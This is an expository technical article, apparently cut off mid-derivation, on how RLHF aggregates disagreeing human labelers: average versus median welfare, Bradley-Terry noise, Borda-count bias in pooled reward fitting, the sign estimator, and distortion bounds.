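# Average and Median Aggregation of Disagreeing Labelers in Preference-Based Policy Learning

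## Labelers, rewards and the suboptimality of a policy

Preference-based policy learning trains a machine-learning system from people's comparisons of its outputs. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation; for a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply. Designers usually cannot write down a formula for a good reply, so they show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to infer a reward, which is a numerical score for any reply, including replies that nobody compared. It then searches for the policy whose replies score highest. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn language models into assistants.

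Labelers, the people who make the comparisons, do not all want the same thing. Since the product is a single policy, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences. One option is to maximize the average of the labelers' rewards, and another is to maximize a median of them. The main argument for the median concerns manipulation. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to shift the policy in their favor, and proposes a median-based algorithm to resist them. However, using the median can reduce average welfare, and quantifying that reduction requires a model of what labelers want and how they answer.

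Designers can ask labelers for scores instead of comparisons. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes and then generalizes a common model of scoring, in which a person's score equals the true reward, plus a personal bias, plus a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. The paper cites experiments in which people chose fairly accurately among a small number of options, which is the usual reason for preferring comparisons. In its own theorems, however, comparisons do better when the bias in people's scores is extreme, but have no provable advantage when bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both kinds of feedback.

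### Noise and disagreement

Two labelers who see the same pair of replies may choose differently because they want different things. Labelers who want the same thing may also disagree if one of them was tired, misread a reply, or found the replies so close that the choice was nearly random.

Even experts often disagree in this way. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts, as one would expect if taste plays a part, but the overall figure does not show how much of the disagreement comes from taste and how much from error.

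Variation within one person's answers is hard to attribute to a clash of values, so it helps to ask the same person twice. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which concerns human evaluation of machine translation, measures how much one annotator's two passes over the same translations differ, and how much two annotators differ from each other.

A person's ratings of nearly identical items can vary a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at pairs of such items rated by the same person. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see any preference there for a reward model to learn. These rates may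 not carry over to comparisons, since the paper acknowledges that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task than rating them.

Still, much of the conflict between people looks like real difference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, the researchers found opposed preferences in about 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. They then read samples of the conflicts and sorted them by cause. Verbosity was the most frequent cause. In one example, two model replies to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift ran to 356 and 53 words, and people split over which they liked. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preferences rather than annotators'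 mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the examples, and nobody asked the annotators for their reasons or tested whether they would answer the same way again.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to split the variation in labels into the difficulty of each item, the stable tendencies of each annotator, and the interactions between annotators. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from annotators' stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement between particular people, rather than from ambiguous items. This is only one case study, but stability is the right thing to look for, because random mistakes would not be consistent for each person.

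The field's vocabulary does not always distinguish mistakes from disagreement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed "human label variation" as a name for plausible differences between annotators, partly because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Yet the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists mistakes and disagreement together under "label noise", with preference ambiguity as a separate item. Similarly, the scoring model that Ji and colleagues describe assumes one true reward, so it treats a person's stable opinion as "bias", a departure from the truth. If there is no single true reward, the designer wants to know that opinion.

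When a labeler has a fixed preference but answers erratically, enough comparisons will reveal that preference. More data won't resolve a conflict between two labelers who want opposite things, because it will only establish more firmly that they disagree.

### A model of what labelers want and how they answer

The simplest formal setting is the contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A context $s$ is drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, and the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a = \pi(s)$. The context might be a user's prompt and the action a complete reply. The features $\phi(s,a)$ are $d$ numbers that describe the reply to that prompt, such as its accuracy, bluntness and length.

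There are $k$ labelers, each of whom gives $n$ comparisons. Labeler $i$ has a reward parameter $\theta_i$, a vector of $d$ weights saying how much they like or dislike each feature. Their reward for a reply is the inner product of weights and features (multiply each feature by its weight, then add):

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a) \rangle.$$

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, use the same linear form to connect RLHF with the theory of voting. Its convenience shows when one asks how much a labeler likes a whole policy. Averaging the reward over contexts gives

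$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\,\langle \theta_i, \phi(s,\pi(s)) \rangle = \langle \theta_i, z_\pi \rangle, \qquad z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\,[\phi(s,\pi(s))].$$

The vector $z_\pi$ is the policy's feature expectation, the average of the feature values that the policy produces. The weights do not depend on the context, so they come outside the average, and labeler $i$'s utility depends on the policy only through $z_\pi$. Even a neural network policy with billions of parameters can therefore be represented by $d$ numbers when computing welfare.

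This simplification limits the preferences the model can represent. A policy that is very blunt on half of all prompts and very gentle on the other half has the same average bluntness as one that is moderate throughout, so if their other averages match, every labeler in the model is indifferent between them. The model also cannot represent someone who likes bluntness only when the reply is accurate, unless the designer adds the product of accuracy and bluntness as a feature.

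Labelers never report $\theta_i$. They report choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their rewards. For replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$P_i(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(s,a) - r_i(s,b))}}.$$

A labeler chooses each option with probability one half when their rewards are equal, and almost always chooses the one with the higher reward when the difference is large. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) justifies the model on the grounds that it allows for noisy or inconsistent answers, especially when the rewards are close.

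Suppose a labeler puts weight 1 on accuracy and −1 on bluntness. Reply $a$ has accuracy 0.8 and bluntness 0; reply $b$ has accuracy 0.4 and bluntness 0.3. The labeler's rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, a difference of 0.7, so the probability of choosing $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-0.7})$, or about 67%. The labeler prefers $a$ but will choose $b$ about a third of the time. This amount of noise is not extreme. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry randomness alone flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels relative to their noiseless versions. Performance still followed the trend found without noise, though somewhat less tightly, and the paper's hypothesis is that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

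A labeler who likes bluntness, with weights 1 and 5, gives the same two replies rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, and so chooses $a$ with a probability of about 25%. If this labeler and the first one answer independently, they contradict each other 58% of the time. But two labelers who both have weights 1 and −1, and so have the same values, contradict each other on this pair 44% of the time. A single conflict is therefore very weak evidence of a difference in values. A long record of each labeler's choices is strong evidence, because over a hundred pairs like this one the first labeler would choose the gentler reply about 67 times and the second about 25.

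This only works if the dataset records who made each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the standard Bradley-Terry assumption that one reward function lies behind all the choices. Pooled training fits that function to everybody's comparisons without tracking the labelers. The same paper reports that when labelers differ in unobserved ways, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences. The comparison between average and median below starts instead from $k$ separate datasets and a separate estimate of each $\theta_i$.

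Bradley-Terry is a convenient but perhaps not very accurate model of noise. It treats errors as fluctuation around a fixed reward, but Ghafouri and colleagues found what may be a systematic error in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, out of 100, than the more consistent half. Some of that gap could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to vary. If the gap is not a ceiling effect, collecting more answers from the same people would not remove the bias.

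The set-up extends to Markov decision processes, in which actions affect later states. Labelers compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the features are summed along each one. The feature expectation averages over the states that the policy itself visits, and utility is still an inner product of $\theta_i$ and $z_\pi$.

### Average welfare and the suboptimality gap

The average welfare of a policy is the mean of the labelers' utilities. Linearity helps again, because the mean of the inner products is the inner product with the mean:

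$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle \theta_i, z_\pi \rangle = \langle \theta_{\text{avg}}, z_\pi \rangle, \qquad \theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the one with the highest $W$ among those available. The suboptimality gap of a policy $\pi$ is its shortfall from that best,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\pi) = W(\pi^*) - W(\pi),$$

which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ does as well as $\pi^*$.

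When everyone shares one reward, as in the problem that Ji and colleagues study, the objective is not in dispute, and a positive gap means that the algorithm has not learned enough to find the best policy. With several labelers the formula looks the same, but using $W$ means choosing the average as the objective. A designer who knows every $\theta_i$ exactly and maximizes a median can still have a positive gap, while one who maximizes the average with the same knowledge has a gap of zero by definition. Under the median objective, the first policy has a gap of zero and the second can have a positive one. A theorem that uses $W$ to bound the suboptimality of a median-based algorithm therefore bounds how far its policy falls short of the best average.

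Dai and Fleisig divide preference modelling into two problems, generalizing a given set of preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate preferences across people. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on generalization. The suboptimality gap combines errors from both, since a policy can fall short because the estimates are poor or because it was optimized for something other than the average.

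One can still accept $W(\pi)$ as the yardstick because it is the expected utility of a randomly chosen labeler, and it takes account of how much people care as well as which side they are on. But it treats a unit of one person's utility as equal to a unit of another's. Under Bradley-Terry, the scale of a labeler's utility depends on how consistently they choose. If all of a labeler's weights double, their tastes point in the same direction, but they choose more consistently (the 67% above becomes 80%) and count twice as much in the average. The comparisons cannot show whether a person who answers more consistently really cares more.

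### Three labelers and two features

A small example is enough to make the average and the median part ways. Let the features be accuracy and bluntness, and let three labelers have reward parameters

$$\theta_1 = (1,-1), \qquad \theta_2 = (1,-1), \qquad \theta_3 = (1,5).$$

These labelers are of the same two kinds as in the worked probability example, but two of them are now gentle. Let $z = (z_1, z_2)$ be a policy's average accuracy and average bluntness, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and suppose that for every point in the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$ there is a policy that achieves it. This assumption is generous because it lets the designer set bluntness freely without giving up any accuracy.

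Labelers 1 and 2 each get utility $z_1 - z_2$, and labeler 3 gets $z_1 + 5z_2$, where $z_1$ is accuracy and $z_2$ is bluntness. All three gain equally from accuracy, so raising $z_1$ to 1 makes everyone better off at any level of bluntness. They disagree about bluntness, since each extra unit lowers the utility of labelers 1 and 2 by one each and raises labeler 3's by five. Suppose the designer knows all three parameters exactly, so noise has no effect. How blunt should the policy be, and how much average welfare is lost if the designer follows a median?

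## What pooled training does with disagreement

A designer needs to know something about each labeler's weights to follow either objective. Pooled training doesn't use this information, and each anonymous answer is in effect the answer of a randomly drawn labeler. The fitted reward still puts some weight on bluntness, which resolves the disagreement among the three labelers, but the reward generally matches neither the average nor the median.

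### Two replies that differ only in bluntness

Suppose two replies are equally accurate and one is blunter by one unit. The three utility differences are then −1, −1 and +5, and the labelers choose the blunter reply with probabilities 0.269, 0.269 and 0.993. If all three answer equally often, the share of answers in its favor approaches

$$\bar p = \frac{0.269 + 0.269 + 0.993}{3} \approx 0.510.$$

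A pooled model fits only the difference $r$ between the two replies' rewards. The likelihood is highest when $1/(1+e^{-r})$ equals the observed share, which gives $r = \log(0.510/0.490) \approx 0.04$, so the pooled reward barely distinguishes the replies. The average of the three utility differences is +1, which clearly favors the blunter reply, and their median is −1, which favors the gentler one just as clearly.

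Labeler 3 has so little influence because a probability cannot exceed 1. If this labeler gained 500 from the blunter reply instead of 5, the average difference would rise to 166, but the pooled reward would rise only from 0.04 to 0.05.

Multiplying every labeler's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which options each labeler prefers or the signs of the average and the median, but it can change the sign of the pooled reward.

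| Utilities multiplied by | Share choosing the blunter reply | Pooled reward difference | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.524 | +0.097 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.510 | +0.04 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.333 | −0.69 | +10 | −10 |

When utilities are small, all three labelers sit on the nearly straight middle part of the logistic curve, and the pooled reward almost equals the average. When utilities are large, the labelers answer almost without error, so the share of answers favoring gentleness is close to the share of labelers who prefer it, which is two out of three. Multiplying the utilities in the example by 1.1 is enough to turn the pooled reward negative.

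### The fitted reward follows the Borda count

With more than two outputs, the pooled fit has a known description. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeler's identity is one example. They proved that the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an output beats the others. (In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.)

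The reason is visible in the condition for maximum likelihood. Let $\bar p(a,b)$ be the pooled probability that output $a$ beats output $b$, let $r$ be the fitted reward, and write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. If the dataset covers all pairs equally, setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives, for every $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b \bar p(a,b).$$

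The right side is the output's total win rate. The left side goes up with $r(a)$, so an output has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher total win rate.

Borda counts mostly don't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. If labelers answered without noise, each would contribute to an output's count only the fraction of outputs they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The few who need the grant need it badly. Mentioning it has the higher average utility, but pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. They also point out that the opposite policy, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

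Pooling preserves the ranking by average utility in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens when people's deviations from the average utility are independent and identically distributed across outputs, under a mild further condition. Careless errors fit this description better than taste does, because someone who likes one blunt reply more than average will probably like the next one more than average too. Majority agreement with the average on every pair does not guarantee this result, because the paper proves that the Borda ranking can still differ from the ranking by average utility.

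The same researchers tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which one part records which reply was more helpful and another part which was more harmless. They evaluated the reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The conflict came from the labelers' instructions, not their values, but the pooled data didn't show the model which instructions lay behind a given label.

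Borda counts also depend on which outputs the designer includes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In the paper's example, half the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. DPO also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. At 4%, DPO ranks the first response above the second, even with unlimited data. This happens because labelers prefer the first response to the third slightly more often than they prefer the second to the third, and that difference has more weight when more comparisons include the third.

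Shirali and colleagues tested how often a different sampling of answer options could change the Borda ranking outside constructed examples. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and inferred a reward for each option within groups of respondents. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of those the top option changed. Because the rewards were inferred from survey answers rather than pairwise comparisons, the 20% is suggestive at best as an estimate for preference datasets.

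A compromise that nobody likes much can also rank first. In another of their examples, one third of people value long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another third value short ones at 4 and long ones at 0, and the remaining third value both at 0. Everybody values medium summaries at 1. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, but medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against each, and so have the highest Borda count.

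Pooled preferences may not be consistent with any reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a case in which the first response beats the second with probability 2/3, the second beats the third with probability 2/3, and the third beats the first with probability 2/3. To match these probabilities, the three reward differences around the cycle would each have to be $\log 2$, but they must add up to zero. Dong et al. split the excess prediction loss of a reward model into an embedding loss, from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and an agreement cost, from cycles like this one. Richer features can reduce the embedding loss while exposing more cycles. In their experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects how the rewards were restricted or fitted, because a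 model with richer features can normally still represent every reward that the coarser features allowed. The loss measures how well a reward predicts the pooled answers, and a reward that predicted them perfectly would still not be the labelers' average.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

No algorithm can recover the average utility difference between the two replies from the same anonymous data. If the three labelers are replaced by three others with utility differences of +1.165, +1.165 and −5, the share choosing the blunter reply is again 0.510, but the average difference is about −0.9 instead of +1. A dataset with one anonymous answer per person has the same distribution in both cases, however large it is, so any algorithm that gets the average right for one population gets it wrong for the other.

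Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for labelers who answer without noise. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any choice model whose probabilities vary continuously with the rewards, including Bradley-Terry.

Linear utilities offer a way out in principle. Let $x = \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)$ be the difference between two outputs' features. When $x$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the pooled probability of choosing $a$ is approximately

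$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \langle \theta_{\text{avg}}, x\rangle.$$

Near-ties therefore reveal the average, as in the first row of the table, but they are also the comparisons that people answer most randomly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) report in *The Sign Estimator* that the errors of the best general estimators shrink like $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

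### Knowing something about who answered

Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target for a single policy. Comparisons determine a person's rewards only up to a constant, since adding 7 to all of them changes none of the person's choices. If a rule combines people's rewards for each output, its ranking of outputs should not depend on these constants. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards (plus a constant) meet this requirement. It excludes maximizing the reward of the worst-off group, and it would also exclude taking the median of people's rewards for each output. But it doesn't exclude taking the median of the labelers' weights for each feature, because adding a constant to a labeler's rewards doesn't change the weights.

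Their first method needs only pairs of answers known to come from the same person. It starts from the approximation that DPO makes implicitly when people disagree, which is to treat the pooled probability as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a person's utility difference and $\bar\Delta$ its average over people. A Taylor expansion adds a correction for the spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}(\Delta).$$

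The variance between labelers can be estimated if each person answers the same question twice, but not from single anonymous answers. If every labeler chose the blunter reply with probability 0.51, a person asked twice would choose it both times about 26% of the time. The average for the three labelers is 38%, because labeler 3 almost always chooses the blunter reply both times.

The correction works well when disagreement is mild but badly when it is strong. With the utilities multiplied by 0.1, the true pooled probability is 0.5242, the uncorrected formula gives 0.5250, and the corrected one gives 0.5245. At the original scale, the true value is 0.51, the uncorrected formula gives 0.73, and the corrected one overshoots to 0.37. In a small synthetic environment with three types of user, Shirali and colleagues found that the corrected method moved the policy toward the one best on average,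 and corrections stronger than the theory recommends moved it further.

The second method assumes much richer data, in which someone from every user type judges every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and it recovers the average exactly in the limit. Under Bradley-Terry, when all types agree, the odds that they chose output $a$ are the product of the individual odds, so the logarithm of these odds is the sum of the utility differences. For the two replies the sum is 3, so when the types agree, they choose the blunter reply 95% of the time. The two gentle labelers occasionally both choose the blunter reply by chance, and they do so more often than labeler 3 chooses the gentler one.

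The price is data. Only about 7.5% of judgments of these two replies would be unanimous, and with the utilities multiplied by ten, about two in a billion. Shirali and colleagues prove that no cleverer loss avoids this. With more than three user types, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. (The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy's probabilities and those of the model it started from.)

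Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on data from three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Pooled DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimity method on 71.7%. Separately fitted reward models reached 89.6% and 93.9%. To build the unanimous dataset, the researchers redrew the simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed. Real labelers would have to answer the same question repeatedly, so the experiment does not test the method's main weakness. The researchers suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type is more practical.

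### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the data anonymous and make an assumption about the population instead. They first describe the bias of pooled training in terms of the labelers' weights. If the feature differences in the dataset follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the pooled fit points in the direction of

$$\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_i(x)\,(1-p_i(x))\,\big],$$

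where $p_i(x)$ is labeler $i$'s probability of choosing the first output. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for a coin flip and close to zero for a near-certain choice, so decisive people count for less. For the three labelers, with independent standard normal differences in accuracy and bluntness, $w_i$ is about 0.18 for each gentle labeler and 0.07 for the blunt one. The pooled fit then gives bluntness about 0.01 times the weight of accuracy, where the average gives them equal weight. The angle between the two directions is about 44 degrees.

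The sign estimator changes only the loss. For comparison $j$, let $x_j$ be the feature difference, and let $y_j$ be +1 if the person chose the first output and −1 otherwise. The estimator looks for the unit vector $\theta$ that minimizes

$$-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N y_j\,\text{sign}\langle\theta,x_j\rangle.$$

In other words, it maximizes the number of answers that $\theta$ gets right and ignores by how much each answer is right or wrong. This loses the length of the vector, but a policy that maximizes reward depends only on the direction.

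The argument assumes that labelers' weights are symmetric around their average $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, so a deviation in any direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the opposite direction. When $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ scores two outputs equally, each labeler who leans toward the first has a counterpart who leans equally toward the second. Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, the pooled probability of choosing the first is exactly one half. If the first output becomes slightly better according to $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, every labeler's probability of choosing it rises, so the pooled probability goes above one half. The majority answer on each pair therefore agrees with $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, and the direction of $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ gets the most answers right. If the feature differences also cover every direction around zero, no other direction does as well.

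The ordinary pooled fit can be biased even when labelers' weights are distributed symmetrically around their average. Aouad and colleagues give the example of two equally common types with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), whose average is (1, 0). The (2, −1) type answers more decisively and so counts for less, and with standard normal feature differences the pooled fit points about 13 degrees away from the average. The sign estimator does not have this bias. Its guaranteed error shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, whatever the number of features. Its loss is hard to minimize exactly, so in practice the researchers replace the sign function with a smooth curve and make it gradually steeper during training.

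Assuming a symmetric population doesn't help a designer choose between the average and the median, though, because the two coincide in such a population. When preferences are skewed, the majority can disagree with the average, and the sign estimator follows the majority. If the three labelers' utilities are large enough for noise to be negligible, labelers 1 and 2 outvote labeler 3 on every pair where they differ, and the estimator returns the direction (1, −1), which is the median here. In the paper's example against pooled training, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a large amount $M$. The pooled fit approves the option however large $M$ is, but so would the sign estimator, because about 51% of the answers favor the option.

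Real populations may be only mildly skewed, and the paper's simulation gives some idea of how the sign estimator performs when symmetry fails. The researchers took 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini state each persona's probability of preferring one reply to another for 43,834 pairs. They fitted 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities, treated those weights as the truth, and generated anonymous choices from them. The angle between the estimated and true average directions was 63 degrees with pooled training and about 42 with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the average's choices was 11.6% with pooled training and 8.2% with the sign estimator according to the paper's table, although the main text gives a somewhat larger improvement. When the researchers increased the variance between personas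 twelvefold, disagreement was 18.2% with pooled training and 11.2% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that used the personas' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. These results are encouraging for such a small change to the training code, but 42 degrees is still a large error, and it is unclear how skewed the personas' preferences are compared with those of real labelers.

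### How bad the loss can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case, even with unlimited comparisons. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\beta$ sets how decisively people answer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method selects, maximized over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

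If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof uses a set of many outputs, one of which is special. A small share $q$ of the population values the special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value it at 0 and everything else at a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. If $q$ is chosen so that the special output wins exactly half its comparisons, which requires $q(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12) \approx (1-q)\beta\varepsilon/4$, then every pair of outputs is tied, and no algorithm can do better than guess which output is special. Yet the special output has average utility $q$, while each of the others has $(1-q)\varepsilon$, and the ratio of the two is the bound above. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for a wide class of methods, including pooled reward training, even with several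 comparisons per person, which might have helped an algorithm find the special output.

| Method | No limit on how far the policy moves | Policy must stay near the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (RLHF or DPO) | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\beta$, or without bound |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$ | about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$ |

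Nash learning also uses pooled comparisons, but it doesn't fit a reward to them. Instead, it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a pooled vote. Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound.

The exponential losses arise because developers usually keep the trained policy close to the pretrained model. Suppose most comparisons are between either $a$ or $b$ and a popular output $c$ that the pretrained model almost never produces. The policy must then choose between $a$ and $b$, but their fitted rewards mostly reflect how they did against $c$. A tiny minority that loves $b$ can make it win more often against $c$ than $a$ does, even though $a$ has a far higher average utility. The losses can be unbounded only if the designer's choices of the two outputs in a pair are correlated.

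Gölz and colleagues give an example in which a person picks their worst option over their best 1% of the time. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the optimal guarantee is a factor of 2.34. For pooled rewards with no limit on the policy, the upper bound is the square of that factor, about 5.5. These factors are ratios, which require a meaningful zero, so utilities here run from 0 to 1. The suboptimality gap is a difference and does not depend on where zero is, so the factors do not translate directly into bounds on it.

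Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real people's ratings of four coffees, and measured welfare on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group that fared worst. Their own method reduced this to 1.08 by serving different coffees to different groups, which a designer who must give everyone the same policy cannot do.

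## Maximizing average welfare from separate labeler models

If the dataset records who made each comparison, the designer can fit a separate reward model to each labeler and average the models. For the three labelers, the average reward parameter is (1, 1), so the best policy has accuracy 1 and bluntness 1. Labelers 1 and 2 each get a utility of 0 from this policy and labeler 3 gets 6, for an average of 2. In practice, the designer has to estimate the weights and decide whether different labelers' weights are on the same scale.

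### Estimating one labeler's weights

Take a single labeler with true weights $\theta$ who has judged $n$ pairs, and let $x_j$ be the feature difference between the two replies in pair $j$. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the vector of weights under which the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded answers the highest probability. Its accuracy depends on which pairs the labeler saw. The covariance matrix summarizes them:

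$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_j x_j^\top.$$

The natural way to measure an error $e = \hat\theta - \theta$ is $\|e\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{e^\top \Sigma e}$, which equals $\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j \langle e, x_j\rangle^2}$. This is the typical error in the estimated reward differences, over the pairs that the labeler judged. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

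$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_\Sigma \le f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on how large rewards can be.

The bound comes from comparing the slope of the likelihood with its curvature. Let $g = \frac1n\sum_j (y_j - p_j)x_j$ be the slope of the average log-likelihood at the true weights, where $y_j$ is 1 if the labeler chose the first reply and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the true probability of that choice. The errors $y_j - p_j$ average zero and have variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$ is at most $d/4n$. The curvature is at least $\gamma\Sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take. Since $\hat\theta$ fits the answers at least as well as $\theta$ does,

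$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|e\|_\Sigma^2 \le \langle g, e\rangle \le \|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|e\|_\Sigma.$$

Dividing by $\|e\|_\Sigma$ leaves an error of at most $\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is typically no more than $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$. The term $\log(1/\delta)$ allows for unlucky samples.

The factor $1/\gamma$ can be large. If rewards never differ by more than 1, $\gamma$ is about 0.2, but if they can differ by 5, it is below 0.007. When a labeler nearly always gives the same answer, a few comparisons show which option they prefer, but estimating how strongly they prefer it takes far more.

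The weights within distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$ form a confidence ellipsoid, which is narrower in directions that the comparisons covered more often.

### Coverage and pessimism

The designer wants to estimate the value of a policy $\pi$, which is $\langle\theta, z_\pi\rangle$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in this estimate is at most $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma \cdot \|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The second factor measures coverage, and it is larger when the comparisons provide less information about the features that $\pi$ produces. Suppose that 90% of a labeler's pairs differ only in accuracy, by one unit, and the other 10% differ only in bluntness, also by one unit. The second factor is then 1.05 for an accurate policy with no bluntness, $z=(1,0)$, and 3.33 for one that is also blunt, $z=(1,1)$.

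Pessimism means ranking each policy by its lowest value over the ellipsoid,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\hat\theta, z_\pi\rangle - f\,\|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and choosing the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest such value. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the true value and $\pi^*$ for the best policy, one can split the gap into

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

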